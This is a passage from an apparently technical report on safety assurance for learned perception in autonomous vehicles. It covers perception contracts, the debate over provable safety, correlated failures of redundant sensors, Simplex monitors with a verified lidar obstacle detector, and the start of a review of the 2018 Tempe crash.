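The algebraic half of the argument still holds after a shift. In the hand example, the contract limited the error to 2 m, but an aircraft that starts within 5 m stays within 5 m for any error up to 5 m. If winter light doubles the errors, to at most 4 m, the conclusion still holds. Only this margin protects against a shift without new data, so the assessor should ask for both the error that the team measured and the largest error for which the proof still works. Li and colleagues likewise recommend that papers report how a guarantee changes as sensing gets worse. If the margin is too small, the team can record at least 139 new runs in winter, recalculate the bounds for the seven regions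 and compare them with those the proof allows. If the new bounds are no larger, the team does not have to redo the proof.

### The dispute over models of the physical world

The same question divides researchers who want guarantees for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a proof that it meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. The proposal has the same structure as the programme of Seshia and colleagues, and Seshia co-wrote the paper.

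Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. He cites the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, for which engineers verified that the software had no internal bugs of certain kinds but proved nothing about the landing itself. His main test case is driverless cars, because developers have spent heavily on them and lives depend on the result, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He argues that engineers will at best obtain guarantees about "rough approximations" of a machine's behavior "over short periods of time".

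He adds that a prover needs accurate data about the starting state of the world as well as a model of how it changes. His examples are from biology, but the problem is worse for a car, because those data come from the car's perception component, which is the part in doubt. If the network misses a cyclist, even a perfect model of traffic will leave the cyclist out of its predictions.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that it attacks more ambitious proposals than those of Dalrymple and colleagues, which concern narrower questions. For perception, this is partly right. A perception contract needs only a limit on the perception error, not a model of how light falls on asphalt, so Dickson's objection applies much more strongly to the geometric and generated cameras than to contracts. Dickson also writes that claims would be far more reasonable if researchers offered estimates of failure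 rates instead of guarantees. Peper and colleagues and Geng and colleagues come close to this by reporting a probability and the data behind it.

Deliberate interference is harder to guard against. Dickson points out that advocates of guaranteed safety want their proofs to hold against adversaries. Someone who paints a false line on a taxiway chooses the conditions, so the frequencies in a team's recordings are a poor guide to what the aircraft will meet, and a contract backed by samples offers no protection. A worst-case proof would, but it needs a model of every image an attacker could cause, and nobody has one. The advocates' case is therefore weakest against adversaries, where they most want proofs.

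### Whether proof and statistics compete

The formula of Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin combines Ĝ, which comes from the proof, with A, for which most of the evidence comes from tests of the real system. Testing can also support G directly, without a proof. If the aircraft completes 3,000 independent runs without leaving the taxiway, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it leaves in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. A proof, however, supports no claim about the real aircraft without conformance data.

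The proof also does not reduce the number of runs needed for that claim, because it takes just as many to show that the aircraft breaks its contract equally rarely. But the proof covers every starting position and every sequence of errors within the contract, including sequences that never occurred in the tests. It also makes each run more informative, because a contract test records how large the errors were, not only whether the aircraft stayed on the taxiway. If the largest error in 3,000 runs was 1.5 m and the proof holds for errors up to 5 m, the team has good reason to think that the true rate is well below 1 in 1,000, although it cannot calculate how far below without further assumptions about rare large errors.

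## Adding redundant sensors and testing whether they fail independently

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the rule of three, under which showing a very low failure rate takes a very large number of tests. Suppose the city car gets a second obstacle detector that uses radar and lidar instead of the camera, and each detector misses the obstacle in 1 of 10,000 approaches. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss in 1 of 100 million approaches. Supporting that figure by testing the pair directly would take about 300 million failure-free approaches. Testing the detectors separately would take about 30,000 each, and the team could then multiply the two rates.

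Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if a camera miss doesn't make a radar and lidar miss more likely. If it does, the car can fail far more often than the product suggests, and the separate test records for the two systems wouldn't show it.

### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

Mobileye has relied on this reasoning since 2017. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems, each built on a different technology, combined by majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The system misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p per hour, and any two miss together with probability at most cp² for some constant c, then the probability of a missed danger is at most 3cp², because there are three possible pairs. The same bound holds for phantom dangers, so the probability of either kind of mistake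 is at most 6cp².

The factor c measures how far the subsystems are from independence, with c = 1 for full independence. For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that about 10⁵ examples per subsystem can replace 10⁹ for the whole system. But at the same p, the bound misses the target if c exceeds about 1.7.

Weast applies the idea to two subsystems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Human drivers have an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, and he wants a dangerous sensing failure no more than once in 10 million hours. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than his goal. This estimate is cautious in one respect, since two failures in the same hour count as simultaneous even if they are half an hour apart.

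Mobileye still makes this case. According to its *True Redundancy* page, each channel senses everything around the car and builds its own full model of the scene. Mobileye says each channel therefore needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that merges its sensors before building a single model needs hundreds of millions after every software update. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a failure support a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 hours for one channel. The page gives no measured rate of joint failures.

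In 2020, Mobileye was running one fleet of development cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone: "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" Software bugs are very unlikely to crash both phones at once, but falling into a lake would expose both to water.

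By 2024, Mobileye had added a requirement that developers eliminate unreasonable risks. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but insufficient. The design has not yet built up a record of driverless operation. In early 2026, more than 100 Volkswagen vans with Mobileye's system were in road tests in six cities, according to Mobileye (2026).

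### The joint failure rate

Let each channel miss with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the channels always miss together. Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p). The probability that both miss is therefore

p² + ρp(1 − p).

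When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's misses that the other channel also makes. The table uses p = 1 in 10,000.

| Correlation | Both channels miss | Share of camera misses that the other channel also misses | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 times |
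| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 60% | 1.7 times |

A correlation of 0.1, weak in most fields, makes joint misses a thousand times more common here than they would be if the channels failed independently. Weast's tenfold margin disappears at a correlation of about 0.0009, and the three-subsystem bound holds only up to about 0.000007. A second channel is still worth having at a correlation of 0.1 because it removes nine misses out of ten, but the team can no longer multiply the two channels' test results to get the joint miss rate.

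Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* how this affects the cost of testing. They start from German road deaths in 2019, require the car to be ten times safer than human drivers, and allot half of the remaining risk to perception. In this most favourable case, the team labels one frame for every 10 m driven, at about €0.78 a frame.

| System | Labelled frames | Cost of labelling |
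|---|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

If sensor channels fail independently, the cost of testing them falls from a third of Germany's annual economic output to the budget of a large engineering project. A correlation of 0.01 between the failures of two channels makes them about 700 times more expensive to test than independent ones.

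### Where common-cause failures come from

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes several channels fail together. Weather can do this even if the channels have nothing else in common. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in fog, where each channel misses 1 obstacle in 100, and neither ever misses in clear air. Each channel's overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, both channels miss in 1 of 10,000 foggy approaches, or 1 in a million overall. That is a hundred times the product of their overall miss rates.

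Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ. The camera misses objects, while the lidar reports phantoms because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They add that radar works well in bad weather, though irrelevant metal objects that don't affect cameras can mislead it. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and dense fog also weakens the returning laser pulses, so the camera and lidar can both miss a distant car.

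Channels that use different sensors can still fail together if they were trained on the same labels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, describe a system that labels recordings automatically, using an expensive all-round lidar and what happened later in the recording. One large teacher network then trains smaller networks for different products. This makes labelling much cheaper. But if both channels were trained on the same labels and the labelling system ignored cables hanging across the road, neither channel would have learned to report them.

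A shared map has a similar effect. The design of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues uses the map to help convert a camera detection into a position on the road. If roadworks have moved a lane since the map was last updated, and both channels use the map to assign vehicles to lanes, both can place the stopped vehicle ahead in the wrong lane.

Some objects are hard for every sensor. A person in a dark, wet coat lying on the road at night has little contrast in the camera image and little height for the lidar to detect. Their radar echo is weak, and radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects. The sensors could all miss this person even when working properly in good weather.

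*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) represents the car's software as a graph, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another and could inherit its faults. The graph determines which learned outputs a lidar-based safety monitor may rely on. An assessor can use such a graph to find everything that feeds both channels, such as a map, a clock or a preprocessing step. But the graph cannot establish statistical independence. It treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither feeds the other, even though both may use the same camera, in which case a dirty lens would cause errors in both.

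### Fusion rules

The rule for combining the channels' outputs determines which errors redundancy reduces. Suppose each channel misses a real obstacle in 1 of 10,000 approaches and reports a nonexistent one equally often.

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles, independent errors | Missed obstacles, correlation 0.1 | Phantom braking, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| either of two channels reports an obstacle | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
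| both channels report it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 100 million |
| at least two of three report it | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 33 million |

If the software requires both channels to detect an obstacle, the car misses obstacles about twice as often as it would with one channel, because a miss by either is enough. A developer under pressure to stop needless braking might be tempted to use this rule, and the specification sheet would still list two sensors. The assessor should ask which rule the software uses at each point, because a tracker that deletes objects seen by only one sensor has the same effect.

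Voting doesn't work for questions such as where the lane is, since three systems can give three different answers. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose that a primary system predicts the lane, a guardian judges whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback supplies another prediction if the guardian rejects the first. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three systems are wrong. If each system has an error rate of ε and the errors are independent, the combined error rate is at most 3ε². Voting relies on the same independence assumption.

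### Programs and networks that failed together

Software engineers tried redundancy long before perception networks existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer votes on the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and each version ran on a million random inputs. Most versions were very good, and six never failed. The students had worked separately, but they found the same cases difficult. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

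Neural networks may be worse in this respect, because they often learn from the same examples. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to classify tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's architecture or its random starting values made almost no difference.

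In the letter experiment with separate training images, each network was wrong on about 10% of the test images. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1%. At the measured correlation, both were wrong on more than 6%.

The two networks' errors were most correlated where the networks were most confident. On the half of the letters with the highest confidence, the correlation was at least 0.96, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabeled test images, which would make two correct networks look wrong together. On the eighth of the letters with the lowest confidence, the correlation fell to about 0.25.

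Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make two networks' errors less correlated by penalising one for making the same mistakes as the other. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, but forcing the correlation below 0.3 reduced the average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

To imitate different sensors, one study showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.24, but all five networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors were independent. The study estimated that the lowest correlation it found would reduce the necessary test data by at most a factor of ten.

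These are toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues write that the findings don't directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. Those sensors differ from one another physically far more than five views of one digit do. Each network was also wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, and a road detector that fails once in 10,000 approaches may make quite different errors. The experiments still show that separate training and separate inputs aren't enough to establish independence, so an assessor needs error data from the car's own channels.

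### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla instead relies on cameras. Its supporters point out that people drive by sight and that road markings, signs and signals are made to be seen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who want radar and lidar as well, say cameras offer high resolution, the texture needed to interpret a scene, and a low price. The low price also allows a large fleet, which can collect data quickly. A million cars that each approach one obstacle a day would record 300 million approaches in 300 days.

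However, missed detections are hard to count in such a fleet. When the camera overlooks an obstacle, no other sensor records the error, so the team learns of it only from a crash, an intervention by the driver or a later review of the video.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. This is a real problem with two channels, since braking whenever either one detects an obstacle doubles the phantom braking in the example. But with the second sensor removed, the car relies on the camera even when the camera is wrong. A team can instead require stronger evidence before the lidar overrides the camera, such as an obstacle that appears in several scans, or add a third channel to break ties.

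One argument against relying on cameras alone is that they measure distance indirectly and work poorly in low sun and bad weather. Adding cameras doesn't solve this, since they are exposed to the same conditions and usually share a network and its training data. If a second network's misses on the same images had a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, it would catch only about 40% of the first network's misses. Another argument is statistical. With a single channel, the team can't multiply its failure rate by that of a second, independent channel, so it has to support the whole claim by direct testing.

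This last objection also applies to many cars with lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that a single network that fuses all the sensors can only be tested directly. The sensors may still improve it, but they no longer have separate failure rates to measure. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* goes further, calling sensor fusion good for driving comfort but "bad for safety". Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz support this with a constructed example in which two sensors are easy to learn from and one is hard. A network trained on all three at once quickly learns to use the easy ones. Its remaining mistakes are then so rare that it learns to use the hard one very slowly, and until it does, it is no better than a single sensor. Training one network per sensor and taking a vote avoids the problem. The example assumes independent errors, so it supports separate training but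 is not evidence that real sensors fail independently.

Adding a sensor to a car does not guarantee redundancy. The Tesla that failed to recognise a light-coloured lorry crossing its path in 2016 had radar, but Electronics360 reports that its perception system was not fully configured for redundancy.

### Testing a claim of independence

Testing for dependence requires running both channels on the same approaches at the same time, because separate test records contain no information about it. Even a joint record provides very little if neither channel misses, since a correlation between errors can only appear when errors occur. If both channels pass the same 30,000 approaches, the team can claim that each misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, and the test supports only the same limit for joint misses.

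The direct method is to collect the camera's misses and check how many of them the radar and lidar also missed. To show that this share is no higher than 1 in 10,000, as independence requires, the team needs about 30,000 camera misses with no joint miss among them. The camera misses once in 10,000 approaches, so collecting them takes 30,000 × 10,000 = 300 million approaches, the same number that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

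Gottschalk and colleagues use the correlation itself and reach the same result as the count of misses. An estimate of a correlation from N samples has a standard error of about 1/√N, so showing that the correlation is no larger than p takes about 2.7/p² samples, or 270 million for p = 1 in 10,000. The formula is crude for events this rare.

Fewer samples still support a weaker claim. After 3 million shared approaches, the camera will have missed about 300 obstacles. If the other channel detected all of them, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 1% of what the camera misses, so the joint miss rate is at most about 1 in a million. That is a hundred times better than either channel alone, and the team can claim it without assuming independence.

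The team can collect 300 camera misses faster by staging difficult approaches or searching old recordings, but the result applies in service only if the collected misses resemble those that occur there. Suppose nearly all the collected misses come from low sun, which hardly affects lidar. If 10% of the camera's misses in service occur in fog, and the other channel also misses half of those, then at least 5% of the camera's misses are joint misses. The joint miss rate is then at least 1 in 200,000, five times the rate the team claimed.

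Another option is to split the ODD by condition, measure both channels in each, and multiply their failure rates only within a condition, as in the fog example. This accounts for shared failures caused by weather, light and any other condition used in the split, but not for those caused by objects that are hard for both sensors in every condition, or by a gap in the labels used to train both.

Tests can refute independence much sooner than they can confirm it. If the correlation is 0.1, the channels miss together in 1 of 100,000 approaches, so 300,000 shared approaches have a 95% chance of including at least one joint miss. Under independence, that chance would be only about 0.3%. An assessor who finds even one joint miss should stop multiplying the two rates and investigate its cause.

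## Limiting reliance on learned perception with a monitor and a fallback

No practical amount of testing can rule out two sensor channels failing together. Runtime assurance instead adds a component that does far less than the network but is simple enough to formally verify. This component takes control when the network's decisions would endanger the vehicle. The original design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control software.

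### How Simplex keeps a vehicle recoverable

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the vehicle. A safe controller does something simple, such as braking to a halt. A monitor decides at every step which controller is in control. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, so it requires no proofs about the advanced controller.

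The monitor's switching rule depends on the set R of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. If the city car is approaching a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s², R contains every state in which the gap is at least the braking distance, v²/12. The proof that the car never leaves R has three steps:

1. The car starts in R.
2. From any state in R, the safe controller keeps the car in R. Here that is true because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount while the car brakes.
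3. The monitor lets the advanced controller act only if the next state will also be in R. Otherwise the safe controller acts, and by step 2 the next state is in R anyway.

By induction, the car is in R after every step, whatever the advanced controller does. Mathematicians call a set invariant if it has the property in step 2.

Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s, 17 m from the obstacle, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The braking distance is 15.0 m. If the car keeps its speed, the gap after the next step will be 15.7 m, so the monitor lets it continue. Another step at that speed would reduce the gap to 14.3 m, less than the braking distance, so the monitor applies the brakes and the car stops 0.7 m from the obstacle.

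Working out R is harder for other machines. Nesti and colleagues describe methods for finding a region from which a simple controller can always restore balance, and they used one to keep a pendulum upright. The reachability tools described earlier are more general but often too slow to run on board. For a small rover with a camera and a lidar, Nesti and colleagues instead set limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles, which is practical but proves less. They also run the network and the monitor separately on the same chip, so that a delay or a cyberattack on the network's side doesn't stop the monitor.

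### Why perception makes the argument harder

The invariance proof is about the real gap, but the monitor has only an estimate of it. If the estimate comes from the same network that drives the car, a cyclist the network misses is also missing from the monitor's calculation. The monitor then calculates a large enough gap and lets the car drive on.

A monitor can avoid this by assuming that any estimate may be wrong. The monitor for the taxiing network described earlier works this way, but in the model it was almost certain to stop the aircraft on a long enough run. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also act as monitors, but they have the high false-alarm rates already described. Perception Simplex instead gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, a lidar algorithm with no learned part. The learned system may use the same lidar, so a faulty sensor can still cause errors in both.

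### Proving that a lidar algorithm detects an obstacle

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues analysed an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams at fixed angles, so the lower beams hit the road close to the car and the higher ones further away. The algorithm works up the stack and calculates the slope of the line from each point a beam hits to the next. The slope is 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a van. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

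In the main proof, two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, and the line from the last road point to the lower hit point has slope α. The slope changes by α at the lower point and by 90° − α at the upper one. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If α is 4°, for example, the algorithm misses the change at the lower point but detects the 86° change at the upper one.

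Any obstacle tall enough to be hit by two beams is therefore certain to be marked. Neighbouring beams spread apart with distance, so the required height y grows with the distance x, giving a condition of the form y ≥ kx + b. The main test sensor, from Waymo's published driving data, has 64 beams covering 20°. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 0.32° apart, and two beams would always hit an obstacle two gaps tall. That gives k ≈ 0.011 and b = 0. For the sensor's actual beam angles, the exact bound is lower, under 0.5 m at every distance up to its 75 m range. Bansal and colleagues then fit a straight line that is never below this stepped bound.

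The even-spacing line shows which objects are difficult. The table treats each object as a box.

| Object | Height | Certain detection from |
|---|---|---|
| Back of a saloon car | 0.75 m | 68 m |
| Person lying on the road | 0.25 m | 23 m |
| Tyre lying flat | 0.20 m | 18 m |
| Brick | 0.10 m | 9 m |

The city car needs 21.7 m to stop from 13.4 m/s, so the guarantee barely covers the person and doesn't cover the tyre.

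The proof also depends on three conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal. This condition fails in rain, fog, dust and smoke, and on very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it, which means at least 17 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, so objects within 6.7 m of this sensor need a second sensor. Further versions of the theorem cover sloping obstacles, hills, small range errors and bodies raised off the ground.

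Bansal and colleagues checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected them by hand and attributed 153 to labels that didn't fit the object and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, which left no misses. However, the inspectors were judging their own method. Obstacles in the same scene are also not independent, so it is safer to count scenes, and 16 scenes without a miss support only the claim that fewer than about 17% of such scenes contain one.

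### From detection distance to a maximum speed

In Perception Simplex, the learned system drives and a lidar algorithm runs beside it. If the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. The safety layer doesn't have to identify the obstacle, because a car that avoids all occupied areas also avoids the objects in them.

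The safety layer also limits the car's speed. Let D be the distance at which the proof guarantees detection, less a small margin, L the longest computing delay and a the braking. The car travels vL before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop in time if vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D. Solving for v gives

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For a simulated car with a 32-beam lidar, Bansal and colleagues obtain a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s, assuming braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m tall. These figures imply that D is about 21 m, although the sensor's range is 100 m, so the spacing of the beams limits the speed much more than their range does. The even-spacing line for 64 beams would allow the same car to drive at about 32 m/s.

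The 0.01-second delay is optimistic. The team measured worst cases of 38 milliseconds for the lidar algorithm and 10 milliseconds for the rest of the safety layer, excluding the wait for a scan. The table gives the limit under other assumptions. The last two rows use the team's rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

| Case | D | Braking | Delay | Maximum speed |
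|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, as published | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s |
| Measured delays plus one turn of a 10 Hz lidar | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.15 s | 16.7 m/s |
| City car, dry road | 21.1 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 13.2 m/s |
| City car, wet road | 21.1 m | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 9.8 m/s |
| City car, haze | 9.9 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8.3 m/s |
| City car, dense fog | 0.9 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1.4 m/s |

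With this lidar, both speed limits in the city car's ODD would have to drop, from 13.4 to 13.2 m/s on dry roads and from 11.1 to 9.8 m/s on wet ones. The car would also need to determine how far the lidar can detect objects at any moment, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

They tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output. At speeds below 17.7 m/s, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the first moment. From some starts, a crash was unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop at this braking rate, so it can't avoid an obstacle 10 m away. Step 1 of the invariance argument excludes such starts. Above 17.7 m/s, the car with the deleted detection crashed more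 often than the car that braked at once.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem covers only the step of the algorithm that separates obstacle points from the road. The complete program also filters out noise and groups points into objects, and the safety layer uses these later steps. If the noise filter deletes a correctly marked obstacle, the car doesn't brake, even though the theorem still holds.

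The proof establishes only that an object is there, not whether it is a child or a bin, or what it will do next. The speed limit protects the car from obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but a crossing cyclist or an oncoming car can make a collision unavoidable at any speed. The algorithm doesn't count a hole or a flooded underpass as an obstacle, because neither rises above the road. A barrier arm 10 cm thick may fall between the beams and go undetected until it is 9 m away, whatever its height.

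The safety layer also corrects only missed obstacles, not bad decisions. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the learned detector misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the detector reports it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer can't compare the two outcomes.

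In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) show the same kind of gap at the mission level. They gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as entering a restricted area or skipping a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its task in 44% of them, the same rate as with no monitor. With a monitor that also checked the route, the car completed its task in 73% of runs.

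### Needless stops and Synergistic Simplex

Nobody has proved a limit on how often the lidar algorithm triggers unnecessary braking. Perception Simplex treats everything in view as being in the car's own lane, so an object beside the lane can trigger the brakes. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in a neighbouring lane and hid it from the learned system. The car finished all ten runs with the learned system alone, in about 10.5 seconds each, but with Perception Simplex it finished one run and came to a full stop in the others.

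Synergistic Simplex reduces such stops by letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane boundaries. This layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. With this rule, the car finished seven of the ten runs, taking about 15 seconds each. All ten runs repeated one scenario in clear daylight, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often a car would stop needlessly in traffic.

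Safety rules normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues prove that such reliance is harmless under certain conditions. The learned function must not send data to the learned obstacle detector or receive data from it, all obstacles must be stationary, and the sensors must work. If the lane boundaries are then correct and only the obstacle detector fails, the failure can't reach the car's driving commands. They also prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then affect both.

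The condition on the lane boundaries matters most. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, since a car with wrong lane boundaries is dangerous anyway. But an error of half a metre may be too small to take the car out of its lane but large enough to make a parked lorry appear to be in the next lane. If the obstacle detector also misses the lorry, Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

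Their risk formulas reflect this. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle alone does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The table gives the risk when the lane and obstacle detectors are both wrong.

| Design | Risk of failure | If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all one half |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |
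| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |

In the experiment, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so it could plausibly get both wrong at once. The team simulated only missed obstacles.

Synergistic Simplex also sends information the other way, from the safety layer to the planning software. Before braking, the safety layer can pass on the obstacle's position and let the software propose a new path. It accepts the path only if it passes the safety check, and otherwise it brakes. This preserves the guarantee, because the car still carries out only checked commands. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs. Both Simplex designs stopped safely every time, but neither car finished its route. In a different simulator, with planning software that could use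 the obstacle's position, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. No single system has yet combined both directions of communication.

### When a full stop is not safe

Step 2 of the invariance argument requires the safe controller to keep the vehicle in a safe state from then on. A full stop does that if every obstacle is stationary, because a stopped car can't run into anything. In traffic, other vehicles can run into the stopped car. A car that brakes hard on a motorway, or stops in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, avoids one danger but faces another. The proof therefore relies on the assumption of stationary obstacles both to make the braking distance sufficient and to make the stopped car safe.

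An aircraft can't stop in flight unless it can hover. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi that lands vertically and has a lidar underneath. If the learned system misses an obstacle in the landing path, the safety layer halts the descent and the aircraft hovers.

They also replace the fixed worst-case braking figure with one that the flight controller updates during the descent, as wind and other conditions change. If neighbouring laser points are 1° apart and the aircraft must detect anything with sides of at least half a metre, the guaranteed detection distance is 14.3 m, where two gaps between points span half a metre. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the aircraft may descend at 7.4 m/s if it can slow down at 2 m/s², but at only 5.3 m/s if it can slow down at 1 m/s². Using the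 current figure shortens the landing in calm air, but the guarantee then depends on that figure being right. The guarantee doesn't cover power cables, which are far thinner than half a metre. The team left the learned part of the air taxi out of its work, so the design has not yet been used to override a learned system.

### Whether moving the proof settles the dispute

Supporters of this approach accept that nobody can prove a large perception network correct, so they verify parts of the system that are easier to reason about. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this for driverless vehicles and drones. They would apply formal reasoning to components whose correctness engineers can specify, and use a Simplex layer during operation. They don't present proof as a replacement for testing, which they rely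 on to find failures and set the monitor's thresholds.

The monitor and fallback make safety easier to justify for stationary obstacles. An engineer can check the argument about the two beams in a few minutes, and its assumptions are about beam angles, object heights and brakes, which people can measure. A perception contract for a network is much harder to support because nobody knows in advance which images will make the network violate it.

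The safety argument still depends on statistics, however. Suppose the learned detector misses 1 in 10,000 stationary obstacles, and the lidar algorithm catches every miss that meets its validity conditions. If only 1% of the misses fall outside those conditions, the car misses about one obstacle in a million. If half of them do, because fog and low objects are difficult for the detector too, the car misses one in 20,000, which is only twice as good as the detector alone. As with two sensor channels, supporting the 1% figure requires observing about 300 of the detector's misses with none outside the conditions.

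This evidence is easier to collect than evidence about a second learned channel because the theorem's conditions are written down. For each recorded miss, the team can measure the object's height, its distance and the visibility to check whether the theorem applies. An assessor should ask for the number of misses to which it applies, the number of needless stops per hour on ordinary drives, and tests of the filtering steps that the theorem leaves out. The learned detector still needs its own evidence for crossing cyclists, oncoming cars and everything else outside the theorem.

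## What crashes and recalls show about the evidence

Tests and proofs predict how a vehicle will behave, and a crash can show which of their assumptions was false. Investigators compare the sensor data with the software's output and the vehicle's actions. Two US agencies publish much of this material: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and investigates possible defects.

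### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table, based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

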